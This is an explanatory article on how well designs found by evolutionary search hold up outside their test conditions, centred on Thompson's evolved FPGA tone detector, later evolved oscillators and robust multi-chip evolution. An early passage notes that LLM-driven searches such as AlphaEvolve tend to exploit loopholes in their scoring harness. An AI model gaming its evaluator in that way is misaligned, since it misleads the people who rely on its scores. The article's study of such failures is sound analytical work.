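# Robustness of designs found by evolutionary search

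## Evolutionary search, fitness and what robustness means

Evolutionary search produces designs by trial and selection. A computer starts with a handful of candidate designs, scores each one, discards the poor scorers, makes altered copies of the rest and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Engineers and computer scientists have used it to produce circuits, antennas, robot bodies, robot controllers and computer programs. Much of its appeal is that it requires only a way to vary designs and a way to score them, with no theory of why they work. For the same reason, one might doubt that a finished design will keep working under conditions other than those in which it was scored.

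Suppose an engineer wants an amplifier with a gain of 10, so that its output signal is ten times as large as its input. A bench instrument measures each candidate's gain, and a program scores the candidate by subtracting 10 points from 100 for every unit the gain is off target. Four random candidates have gains of 4, 7, 12 and 15, so they score 40, 70, 80 and 50. The program keeps the two best, with gains of 7 and 12, and makes two copies of each with small random changes to the component values. The copies have gains of 6, 8.5, 11 and 14, so they score 60, 85, 90 and 60. The program then keeps the best two of all six amplifiers, with gains of 11 and 8.5, and repeats the process. In one round the best score has risen from 80 to 90 without anyone having to work out which component to change.

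The score is the candidate's fitness, and the instrument and scoring program together make up the evaluator. Selection acts only on what the evaluator measures. This bench measures gain, so an amplifier that runs hot, drains its battery in an hour or picks up part of its signal from a nearby cable is as likely to survive as one with the same gain and none of these faults. Adrian Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, which a search scored on a single physical chip, is the classic example of what can happen as a result.

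The same holds when the candidates are programs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite short pieces of code and a fixed "harness" to score the results. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three mathematical problems, the harness sets the test cases, the rules for a valid output and the score. According to the paper, such searches tend to stagnate or exploit loopholes in the evaluator unless the score is smoothly graded. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), on a problem in algebraic geometry, describes checking whether perfect scores resulted only from a weak test suite or a scoring defect.

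Engineers also choose a score partly because it guides the search well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem about touching cylinders. The score could have been the number of cylinders that touch, but a score based on the distances between them made the search faster and more successful. So fitness is often a stand-in for what the engineer wants, even before anyone moves the design to a new setting.

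### Robustness, generalisation and overfitting

The bench in the example stands in a room at 30 degrees, with one power supply and one batch of components. These are the design conditions, under which the search scored its candidates. Robustness is how well a finished design keeps its performance when conditions depart from them. Beyer and Sendhoff (2007), in their survey *Robust optimization*, describe the aim as designs that are immune to production tolerances, parameter drift during operation and model sensitivities, though robustness comes in degrees. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, separate small variations in the design itself, such as a resistor made slightly off its specified value, from small variations in the environment, such as a colder room. Robustness also depends on which changes are considered. For example, an amplifier can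 keep its performance in a cold room and fail on a different power supply.

Generalisation is performance in situations substantially different from those of the search. Moshaiov and Zadok (2020) distinguish it from robustness in this way in *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counterpropagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation*. They concede that "small" and "substantial" are vague, and that some researchers use the two terms interchangeably. Their own experiment clearly tests generalisation, because they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in one maze and tested them in another with a drastically different layout. Ordinary feed-forward networks, which turn sensor readings directly into actions, failed in the second maze, but networks that first sort the readings into clusters succeeded. For the amplifier, a room five degrees colder would test robustness, while a switch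 from steady tones to speech would probably test generalisation. Many changes fall in between, and for those it is more useful to say what changed than to argue over which term applies.

Overfitting means gaining fitness by exploiting features peculiar to the design conditions. Moshaiov and Zadok treat it as the opposite of generalisation. They cite Pinville and colleagues' observation that it is hard to avoid because a small set of training situations soon produces overfitted designs, while a larger set takes too long to run on every candidate. A design evaluated in a simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors, and the resulting loss of fitness in the physical world is called the reality gap.

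A drop in performance does not by itself establish overfitting. Every amplifier may lose gain at 60 degrees because that is a hard condition. To establish overfitting as the cause, researchers have to show either the peculiar feature that the design relied on or a comparable design that lost less under the same change.

### Averages and worst cases

Write *f*(*x*, *c*) for the fitness of design *x* in condition *c*. A search at one temperature maximises *f* at a single value of *c*. An engineer who cares about other temperatures has to combine several values into one objective, and there are two common ways of doing it:

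Mean objective: E over *c* of *f*(*x*, *c*), the expected fitness when conditions vary as they will in use.

Worst-case objective: min over *c* of *f*(*x*, *c*), the fitness in whichever condition suits the design least.

In a hypothetical comparison of two finished amplifiers, design A scores 100 at 30 degrees and 40 at both 20 and 40 degrees, while design B scores 85 at all three. A search that tests only at 30 degrees picks A. If the three temperatures are equally common, B wins on both the mean (85 against 60) and the worst case (85 against 40). If 30 degrees instead occurs 90% of the time, the mean for A becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, so A wins on the mean but still loses on the worst case.

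The ranking switches at 75%, where 40 + 60 × 0.75 = 85. Two engineers could therefore agree on every measurement of A and B but disagree about which is better because they expect different weather. A is a specialist, good in a narrow range of conditions, and B is a generalist, acceptable across a wide range. The mean seems a fair guide for a radio that crackles on cold mornings, but A's score of 40 is hard to ignore for a part that nobody can reach to repair.

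Kruisselbrink's *Evolution strategies for robust optimization* (2012) lists another possible objective, the probability that performance clears an acceptable threshold. If the amplifier in the last example must score 80, A passes 90% of the time and B always passes. Jin and Branke note that good and bad deviations can cancel in a mean, so a design with large swings may look robust. Some researchers therefore treat the mean and the variance as separate objectives. Low variance alone is not enough, since an amplifier that scores 10 at every temperature has no variance but performs poorly.

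These objectives require different amounts of knowledge. To compute a mean, the engineer must know how often each condition occurs, whereas the worst case requires only the list of possible conditions. Kruisselbrink classifies uncertainty along these lines and adds a class in which even the range of variation is unknown, so neither formula can give a trustworthy answer. For example, a minimum over three temperatures doesn't account for humidity. Even with a complete list, the engineer may be unable to test every combination of conditions. Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018), in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, point out that this is feasible only when few things vary and each takes few values. Otherwise the search must use a sample. In their experiments on pole balancing, car racing and robot swarms, testing each candidate under a fairly small number of different conditions was enough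 to produce highly robust controllers.

The design itself can also vary, because factories do not build exactly what a drawing specifies. If *d* is the random manufacturing error, the mean objective becomes the expectation over *d* of *f*(*x* + *d*, *c*). Jin and Branke observe that this generally equals the fitness of the design as drawn only where fitness is linear in the design variables. On a sharp peak, errors in either direction lower fitness, so the mean is below the fitness of the design as drawn.

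Kruisselbrink built a small example to show how much this can matter. A design has one setting, between 0 and 10, and the aim is to minimise a cost. The cost has a deep, narrow dip at 7, a slightly shallower and wider dip at 5, and a nearly flat shelf just below 4. The error is uniform, up to 0.5 in either direction. Working his formula through at three settings gives these costs:

| Setting | Cost as drawn | Mean cost with error | Worst cost with error |
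|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.48 |
| Just below 3.5 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.04 |

Each column has its minimum in a different row. An ordinary search would settle on 7, where the cost as drawn is zero but the cost as built averages 0.91. Kruisselbrink chose the function to show that the minima can differ, and he says that on other problems the choice of objective makes no difference. But the first column alone isn't enough to tell which kind of problem one has.

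### Why the winning score is too high

So far every score has been exact, but real evaluators are noisy. Instrument readings fluctuate, simulations use random numbers, and a test set is only a sample of possible tests. Picking the highest score selects both for good candidates and for evaluation errors that happened to favour them, so noise inflates the winner's score even when conditions never change.

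The argument holds for any noise distribution, as long as each score is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves it in two steps. First, the winner's measured score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, because the highest score wins. Second, the winner's true value is at most the best candidate's true value. The winner's score therefore overstates its true value by at least as much as the best candidate's score overstates its own, which is zero on average.

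How large is the inflation? Ben-Haim reproduces figures from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler for candidates of identical true value with independent, normally distributed noise. The top score exceeds the truth by 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates and by 1.54 with ten. Evolutionary searches go through far more than ten. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general integral, which for the largest of *n* draws reduces to

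*n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For *n* = 1,000 it comes to about 3.24. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 1,000 equally good candidates therefore scores about 16 points above its true value. Should all of them deserve a 70, the winner will show about 86, and a second measurement will on average bring it back to 70.

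Averaging *n* evaluations of each candidate divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*. With 25 evaluations per candidate, the standard deviation falls from 5 points to 1, and the inflation falls from 16 points to about 3. This requires 25,000 evaluations instead of 1,000, a serious burden when each takes an hour of simulation.

The inflation is largest when the candidates are equally good. In Smith and Winkler's figures, it is only 0.22 standard deviations for three candidates whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.05 when they lie two apart. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the same pattern for randomised experiments, where the bias is largest with small samples, heavy noise and near-ties. Near-ties are probably common late in an evolutionary search, because most candidates are slightly altered copies of a few survivors. But close copies may also share the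 same errors, which would reduce the inflation.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in a loop where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that scores better. They compared the loop's final score with accuracy on a held-out test, which played no part in the search. When the loop used 16 test items to choose between versions, its own score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The loops kept one current version rather than a population, but they used the same keep-if-better step described above. The larger selection set led to larger real gains on a question-classification task but not on a set of school mathematics problems. An inflated score overstates how well a design performs, but it does not show that the design is bad.

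Pagliuca and Nolfi distinguish measurement noise from varying conditions. With measurement noise, a candidate has one true fitness that the evaluator measures imperfectly, whereas with varying conditions its true fitness is different in each. The two are easy to confuse because repeated testing seems to address both. But a thousand measurements of design A at 30 degrees would establish its fitness of 100 there without revealing its fitness of 40 at 20 degrees.

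The two problems occur together when a search assigns conditions at random, because the top-scoring candidate has then typically drawn easy ones. Pagliuca and Nolfi propose testing the leading candidates again in new conditions and choosing on that result. They also propose rescoring survivors in each round, so that a lucky candidate cannot survive on an old score. Once the second test is used to choose the winner, it is no longer held out, so an unbiased score for the chosen design requires a third test.

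If an amplifier scored 100 during the search and 88 in a customer's cold garage, some of the 12-point drop may be because luck raised the first score. A fresh test at 30 degrees would show how much.

### What people do with an evolved design

People choose the conditions used in each of these formulas. Someone who knows that the amplifier will sit beside a boiler may foresee a problem that the bench tests did not measure. Whether people can tell by inspection that a design will be robust is an empirical question, and the evidence is easy to mix up because people take part in at least four ways.

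An evolved design can be compared with one made by a person. For example, if an engineer builds her own amplifier to the same specification as an evolved one, testing both at several temperatures shows which holds up better. The tests don't show whether she could have predicted the evolved amplifier's weaknesses, since she may never have looked at it.

She may instead judge a finished design by studying the circuit diagram or watching it run, and give an opinion on whether it will work elsewhere. This is human assessment in the strict sense. Her opinion is a prediction, and checking it requires a later test under changed conditions. A remark that the circuit looks too strange to trust may be sound, but it is not a measurement of robustness.

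If she edits the design, for example by removing a component that seems to do nothing and adding a capacitor to steady the supply, the amplifier that goes into service is partly hers. Its later success or failure can't be attributed to the search alone, and only a test of the unedited version would show what the edits contributed.

Finally, she may read a design before it is used and decide whether to block it. This filters the designs, so a good record among those in service partly reflects her judgment. Blocked designs are seldom tested in the field, so people seldom find out whether she was right to block them.

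All four roles leave the scoring to the evaluator. Jin and Branke also describe searches for art and music in which a human user scores the designs and soon gets tired. In these searches, the user's judgement is the fitness. The search selects designs because the user likes them, so the user's approval of the final design is not an independent check on it.

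## A tone-detecting circuit evolved on one chip

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex first reported his tone detector in 1996. It ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit changes when a computer loads new configuration bits. His chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell computes a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours and can pass the result to any of them. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search that used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. No combination of those bits can damage the chip, so the search could safely test any of them.

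The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, or with a resistor and capacitor to filter them, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Thompson writes that many people thought a hundred such cells could not do it.

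The search kept 50 candidates at a time, starting from random strings of bits. In each generation it copied the best candidate unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents picked by rank, with an average of 2.7 random mutations in each. Each evaluation took five seconds, so 5,000 generations needed about two weeks of testing, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

### How the circuits earned their scores

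For each evaluation, a tone generator played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, which gave a reading proportional to the average voltage. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness was

| *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |.

The score is highest when the output is always high for one tone and always low for the other. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone gets the high output, and the best circuits swapped the two outputs late in the search.

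The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ correct for a slight difference in how the integrator responded to the two frequencies. A circuit that merely connects its input to its output passes on a square wave, which is high half the time at either frequency, so both averages should be 2.5 volts and the score zero. With both constants at 1, however, the integrator's uneven response gave such circuits a small score, and the search never progressed beyond them. Thompson measured the effect and set *k*₁ to 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ to 1/30,527.973, a correction of about 0.7%.

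An earlier version of the evaluator recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. It also failed, according to Thompson, because this kind of search needs a score that reflects very small improvements. Even with the final version, the best of the 50 initial random candidates held its output at 5 volts whatever the input. Thompson attributes its slightly positive score to noise.

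### What a person could see on the oscilloscope

Thompson monitored the circuits' output on an oscilloscope throughout. At generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 1,100, it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. This partial solution had disappeared by generation 1,400, and the waveforms that followed were so irregular that, in Thompson's words, they "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

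A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output normally ends up fully high or fully low. Digital designers follow rules, usually involving a clock, that give each gate time to settle before another gate uses its output. The fitness function did not reward following these rules, and the search produced circuits whose gates worked as amplifiers at voltages between high and low.

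The waveforms looked wrong at generation 2,550, but stopping the search then would have missed a later circuit that did the job. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect in the photographs, though it still had spikes too rare to show in them. The spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the remaining generations brought no visible change.

The oscilloscope was more useful when he looked for the cells the circuit needed. He wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and measured the fitness again. If the fitness did not fall, the cell stayed fixed. Otherwise, the program released it. In the end, 32 working cells were enough.

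The program's evaluations were longer than those in the search, but they still could not detect the small loss of fitness from fixing individual cells in part of the top-left corner. Fixing all of these cells did noticeable damage. Thompson therefore checked them by hand, fixing a cell and then watching the screen for several minutes for infrequent spikes. The fitness function barely registers such spikes because it averages. A 10-microsecond spike changes the reading for a half-second burst by at most one part in 50,000, but a person can see it on the screen. Thompson did better partly because he watched for longer, and a program that counted spikes for several minutes might have done as well.

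### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson had also traced the wires back from the output and removed from the diagram everything with no path to it, about half of the cells and connections. Some of the removed cells still affected the circuit's behaviour. Holding one of those in the top-left corner constant caused stray pulses or a small delay when the tone changed. Holding one in the bottom-right corner constant degraded the circuit severely, although the cell's own result was not routed anywhere. Two live connections did pass through that cell, however. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

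Popular retellings exaggerate this. Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) attributes the circuit's behaviour partly to "quantum weirdness", a mechanism that Thompson does not propose. A reader commented under the article that disabling any one of five disconnected cells left the chip unable to tell the tones apart. That is true of at most one of them, the cell in the bottom-right corner.

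When Thompson later studied the circuit more closely, he could detect no activity during an input pulse that might have measured the pulse's length. Each pulse is the high half of a square-wave cycle, lasting 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the feedback loops in most of the circuit settle into a fixed state, and the loop that drives the output is still as well. Yet about 200 nanoseconds after the input falls, the circuit settles on the output that matches the length of the pulse.

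He searched carefully for hidden activity. Power consumption fell back to its resting level during the pulse. He routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and built a small circuit on the chip to catch very short pulses, but neither method detected any activity. He also ruled out self-heating as the timer. His best guess, which he was not sure of, was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

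The rest was easier to explain. The pulse length changes how one part of the circuit starts to oscillate when the input falls, and the other parts turn that difference into a steady output. They depend on precise delays along a few wires. The puzzling disconnected cells all lie on or beside those wires. When Thompson altered the delays in a simulation of these parts, the effect was similar to that of interfering with the cells.

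Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, a column in an electronics magazine, argues that a circuit nobody can fully understand is hard or even impossible to verify. Thompson's analysis partly answers this objection. Such circuits might run normally for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which a five-second test would not reveal. Thompson found that every high half-cycle forces this circuit back into the same logical state, and concluded that long-term trouble of this kind was very unlikely. This is human assessment in the strict sense, and it rests on a mechanism he had checked, even though he could not explain the timing.

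### Heat, cold and a different piece of silicon

Thompson also tested the finished circuit outside its design conditions, beginning with other frequencies. The two tones were actually 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, which were easier to generate. With the chip's case at 31.2 degrees Celsius, the output was steady at 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, it pulsed between the two voltages. The lower tone could therefore rise by about half, and the upper one fall by more than half, before the output began to pulse. Thompson says this might be considered generalisation, though a tone in the middle range has no correct output.

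Warming or cooling the chip shifts these thresholds. The case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 degrees during the search, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. To test it outside the range, Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0 degrees, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped from the correct 5 volts to 0 for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 degrees, the output for the 1 kHz tone rose from the correct 0 volts to 5 for a small fraction of the time. He does not give the exact temperatures at which the errors began.

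These figures contradict the claim, in another comment under the Hackaday article, that a one-degree change in room temperature throws the circuit off. The errors Thompson recorded occurred 11.8 degrees above and 7.7 degrees below the middle of the range. The commenter adds that temperature was never considered during the search. Thompson doesn't describe varying it on purpose, but the case temperature did vary over those weeks, and a family of circuits that failed on a warm afternoon would probably have died out. The circuit's only time reference is the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more of it.

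The disconnected cells also raised the worry that the circuit would stop working on another chip of the same model, since no two chips are exactly alike. As a first test, Thompson loaded the whole final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best individual lost about 7% of its fitness, so the gap between its average outputs for the two tones shrank from about 5 volts to about 4.65. Another individual came within 0.1% of perfect fitness. After 100 more generations in the new region, the search restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the old region, its best individual also lost fitness, but another member worked perfectly.

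The best individual lost fitness in the new region because it had overfitted to the old one. The new region's difficulty was apparently not the cause, since a close relative did almost perfectly there. That relative's success is only partly reassuring, because Thompson found it by testing the population in the new region. An engineer who had to choose one design beforehand would presumably have picked the top scorer and accepted the 7% loss in fitness.

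Later he tried the configuration on a second chip that had not been used in the search. It performed worse there, which supports his fear that the circuit would be tied to its chip, but he gave no percentage to compare with the 7%. The tests on the first chip suggest that a population could adapt quickly. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

### Real hardware and simulation

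*On the Practicality of Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method* says that most studies of evolvable hardware rely on simulators, an approach it calls extrinsic evolution, in contrast to intrinsic evolution on a physical device. Scoring candidate circuits in a simulator avoids the problem of individual chips, because a simulated transistor has no individual quirks for the search to exploit. The search can still exploit whatever the simulation or the score leaves out.

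The Hackaday article also describes an evolved circuit whose familiar appearance would have been a poor guide to whether it worked. A hobbyist named Henrik used a standard circuit simulator to evolve an inverter, which turns a high signal into a low one and vice versa. After 2,000 generations, the result looked nearly identical to a textbook design. But his score ignored the current through the transistors, and according to Hackaday, anyone who built the circuit would burn them out. Henrik later added current to the measurements.

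Thompson's circuit worked on the chip but not in simulation, the reverse of the usual reality gap. He simulated it with many different delays and stray capacitances, and it never worked. He also built it from separate small chips that imitated the FPGA's gates, and this version failed too. A search that scored candidates in his simulator would have rejected the circuit.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, say that simulation dominates because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy of a device. They argue that ignoring the imperfections of individual chips is wasteful, since a search may be able to use them. That would suit a product whose maker can run a search on every unit, but relying on imperfections is a problem when a design has to be copied onto thousands of chips. The evidence from evolved oscillators is worse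 than Thompson's 7%.

### Evolved oscillators

An oscillator switches its output between high and low at a regular rate. Huelsbergen, Rietman and Slous (1999), at Bell Labs, evolved oscillators directly on FPGAs and described them in *Evolving oscillators in silico*. The circuits came close to the target frequencies, but their output varied with temperature and with the piece of silicon used. The researchers considered this bad for conventional uses but possibly good for circuits that keep adapting. Running the chips below their specified voltage often produced more and better solutions, so the best conditions for a search may differ from those of normal use.

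Some of the apparent accuracy also came from how the evaluator measured frequency. The circuits met the fitness goal by running at a harmonic, a whole multiple of the target frequency, that the evaluator could not distinguish from the target. Suppose an evaluator reads the output once every millisecond and checks that the readings alternate between high and low, as they would for a 500 Hz signal. A 1,500 Hz signal switches three times between readings, so its readings also alternate, although an oscilloscope would show the difference.

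This kind of work became difficult when Xilinx discontinued Thompson's family of chips and manufacturers stopped publishing what their configuration bits meant. Years later, hobbyists and engineers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used the iCE40 to evolve circuits without a clock and tested how much the results depended on a particular chip.

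They began with an oscillator they had designed by hand, a chain of all 96 logic blocks in the middle of the chip. It ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz on four chips of the same model at room temperature, so the fastest was about 6% above the slowest. Variation between chips therefore also affects hand-designed circuits, at least those without a clock.

Next they evolved an oscillator to reproduce an early circuit of Thompson's with a period of about a millisecond. A microcontroller counted pulses for one second, and the fitness was 1/|*f* − *n*|, where *f* is the target frequency and *n* the count. A circuit scores 0.01 if it is 100 pulses off, 0.25 if it is 4 off, and 1 if it is 1 off. The best score rose to about a quarter of the maximum in 70 generations and then jumped to the maximum within five more, although that jump was an improvement of only three pulses.

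On an oscilloscope, the winner hardly looked like an ordinary oscillator. Its output stayed high but dipped at irregular intervals, and the microcontroller counted each return to high as a pulse. Over repeated measurements, the frequency missed the target by as much as 100 Hz, so the circuit could score 1 in one second and about 0.01 in another, with no change of chip or temperature. Part of its winning score was probably luck of the kind described in the previous section. Whitley and colleagues suggest that a one-second test may be too short to enforce regularity, and that the steep fitness function may also have contributed.

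They then loaded the same configuration onto three other chips. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, some 30 times too fast. Heating the original chip to 62 degrees raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After being refrigerated at 7 degrees, the chip gave no output for several minutes, until it warmed up.

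The evolved oscillator failed completely on two chips, while the hand-made one showed a 6% spread. This suggests that evolved circuits are more fragile, but the two oscillators had different tasks. The hand-made one could run at whatever rate its chain of gates produced, while the evolved one had to produce pulses thousands of times more slowly from similarly fast components. Whitley and colleagues report no heating test for the hand-made circuit and no hand-made design for the slower task. Their hot test was also harsher than Thompson's, which stopped at 43 degrees. The results do show that an evolved circuit can fail completely on a nominally identical chip, which Thompson could not determine by moving a circuit within one chip.

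In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were also trying to evolve the tone detector again. The documentation for *BitstreamEvolution*, their open-source software, lists fitness functions based on pulse counts and voltage variations but none for telling tones apart. Another project succeeded first. Its paper, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), reports a tone detector evolved on the iCE40, with a set-up that could load candidates over 130 times faster than previous approaches. An earlier experiment, described in *Evolution in Materio*, produced one in a physical material instead of a chip, using tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz, although some attempts failed. Both results suggest that Thompson's success was not a fluke of one obsolete chip. But repeating the search successfully does not show that the circuit it finds will still work when moved.

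Some later work gives the search the same freedom that Thompson did. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) evolved networks of 100 logic elements to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy reached almost 60%, up from about 31% for the best untrained network with a conventional classifier attached. A traditional neural network could reach at most about 87% on the same shrunken images. In another task, the network had to repeat its input after a delay, and the chip's capacitance and signal delays served as its memory. These properties vary between chips and with temperature, but Norman-Tenazas and colleagues report no test on a second chip or at another temperature.

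Other researchers have given up some of that freedom. In *Neuroevolving Electronic Dynamical Networks*, Whitley (2024) runs neural networks on an FPGA and evolves their parameters. The chip does ordinary digital arithmetic, so its individual quirks should matter much less. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) replaces evolution with a trained network that configures the gates. Because the gates settle into ordinary logic, engineers can still check the finished circuits by formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit does what its specification requires.

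## Circuits evolved to work across chips, temperatures and faults

To address the fragility of his tone detector, Thompson changed the test but left the search free to find any circuit. Circuits had to work on several chips at once, some hot and some cold, so exploiting a quirk of one chip no longer raised a candidate's score. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) reports the experiment, and Gordon and Bentley describe it in their survey, *On Evolvable Hardware*.

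### Scoring on several chips at once

Thompson specified an operational envelope, a range for each factor that affected the existing circuit: temperature, power supply, differences in fabrication, packaging, nearby electronics, output load and the circuit's position on the chip. He then evolved the final population of the earlier search further on five FPGAs held at the limits of the envelope.

In their survey, Gordon and Bentley report "a level of robustness" in four out of five cases. They do not say whether a case is a chip or a run, and they give no temperatures or error rates. They also note that success at the limits did not guarantee success everywhere between them. The search used all five chips, so even a perfect result would show robustness only to those chips. Gordon and Bentley mention no held-out test on a sixth chip.

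Scoring each candidate on five chips in turn would extend the original two weeks of testing to ten weeks, while scoring it on all five at once requires five sets of equipment to heat, cool and power the chips.

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, again evolved a tone detector under a range of conditions, but they also supplied a steady 6 MHz signal that the circuit could use as a clock or ignore. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of slides for a university course, give the fitness function:

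*E*(*c*) = (1/2*T*) × | sum of *i*(*c*, *t*) over the 1 kHz tones − sum of *i*(*c*, *t*) over the 10 kHz tones | − *P*(*c*)

*P*(*c*) = *w* × (1/2*T*) × sum over all *t* of max(*R*(*c*, *t*) − 1, 0)

*F* = min over *c* of *E*(*c*)

Here *c* is one of four chips, *t* is one of *T* test tones, *i* is the output reading and *w* is a weight. *R* is evidently the number of times the output switches during a tone. The first switch carries no penalty, because the output has to change when the tone does.

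The last line is the worst-case objective from the amplifier example, with chips in place of temperatures. A circuit that hardly works on one chip scores low, however well it works on the other three.

Brief spikes barely affected the original score. With the penalty *P*, any spike that the equipment is fast enough to count lowers the fitness, however short it is.

The search kept one circuit, made three random changes to the settings of its cells, and undid them if the score fell. An observer decided when to stop.

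The finished circuit used the clock. Gordon and Bentley report that when Thompson and Layzell ran the design in a digital simulator, it behaved exactly as the real circuit did. Thompson's earlier tone detector had never worked in simulation, which leaves out coupling through power wires and other physical effects that the detector seemed to need. A new circuit that depended on such effects should have failed in the simulator too. Because the simulator had played no part in the search, its agreement with the real circuit is the best available evidence that the new circuit was not tied to its four chips. The evidence is indirect, because neither Gordon and Bentley nor Silva and Floriano report a test on a fifth chip or at a temperature outside the envelope. Silva and Floriano say only that the circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes of temperature.

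The circuit's internal behavior was still strange, with simulated waveforms full of transients, the brief pulses that gates emit before they settle. Conventional designers avoid transients, but Miller and Hartmann say in *Untidy Evolution* that Thompson's robust clocked circuits exploited them. Thompson hypothesized that a search can find circuits that obey digital logic, and so gain its robustness, but that a human digital designer would not consider. According to Silva and Floriano, nobody can explain exactly why the circuit works. Even so, an engineer with a simulator could predict its output for any input, which nobody could do for the earlier tone detector.

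### When more test cases do not help

Varying the tests does not always produce designs that generalise. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson (a different researcher from Thompson), who evolved circuits to multiply two three-bit numbers, scoring candidates on only part of the multiplication table. The circuits failed on the rest of the table, even when the search drew a new random set of cases in every generation. Some circuits evolved to calculate square roots did better, giving acceptable approximations when the missing cases tested only the low-order bits, which matter least to the answer.

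Gordon and Bentley cite another group's observation that each row of the multiplication table carries the same amount of information. There is therefore little reason to expect a circuit that is right on 50 of the 64 rows to be right on the other 14. By contrast, a transistor behaves much the same at 35 degrees as at 30 and 40, so a circuit that works at 30 and 40 will probably work in between. This difference may be why varying the operating conditions succeeded where varying the inputs failed.

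It can also take less work to exclude fragile circuits from the start. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba evolved circuits in a logic simulator for a simple programmable chip. They allowed no feedback, so no candidate could depend on the exact timing of its gates, and a circuit that worked in the simulator would also work on any such chip in standard conditions. This rule narrows the search, and would have excluded Thompson's first tone detector, which relied on feedback loops.

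### What a logic gate needed before it could be manufactured

A bad design can be replaced in seconds on an FPGA, but not once it has been manufactured as a chip. Gordon and Bentley note that John Koza's group evolved many analogue circuits in a simulator but could not build them, because the simulated circuits used currents that real components cannot carry. In 2004, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues reported what they believed was the first evolved circuit layout made as a dedicated chip, in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*. The team, mostly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), had noticed that evolved designs, including their own, did not normally work outside the tight conditions of the search.

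Their earlier logic gates had failed in ways that ordinary tests for human designs did not catch. One OR gate had evolved under a test that always applied the four input combinations in the same order. It responded well in that order, but its output was very slow to fall when the researchers later tried other orders. They therefore tested every input transition that mattered, which took seven input steps instead of four and made each simulation longer.

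An evolved AND gate worked when its output drove a fixed capacitor, but its output voltage degraded when it had to drive a copy of itself. The search had connected the inputs to transistor terminals that draw current from the preceding circuit. Stoica and colleagues suggest using a copy of the circuit as the load during testing. They also found that logic gates that could drive one another evolved almost ten times faster when inputs were allowed only at the transistors' gate terminals, where almost no current flows.

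One evolved NAND gate gave the right answers when its inputs changed every few microseconds but wrong ones when they changed over seconds. Some of the evolved circuits worked only if the inputs switched before a stored charge had drained away. Engineers take for granted that a logic gate should work at both speeds, so nobody had included that requirement in the fitness function. The fix was a simulated test long enough to expose the leak, with time steps short enough to measure the gate's speed.

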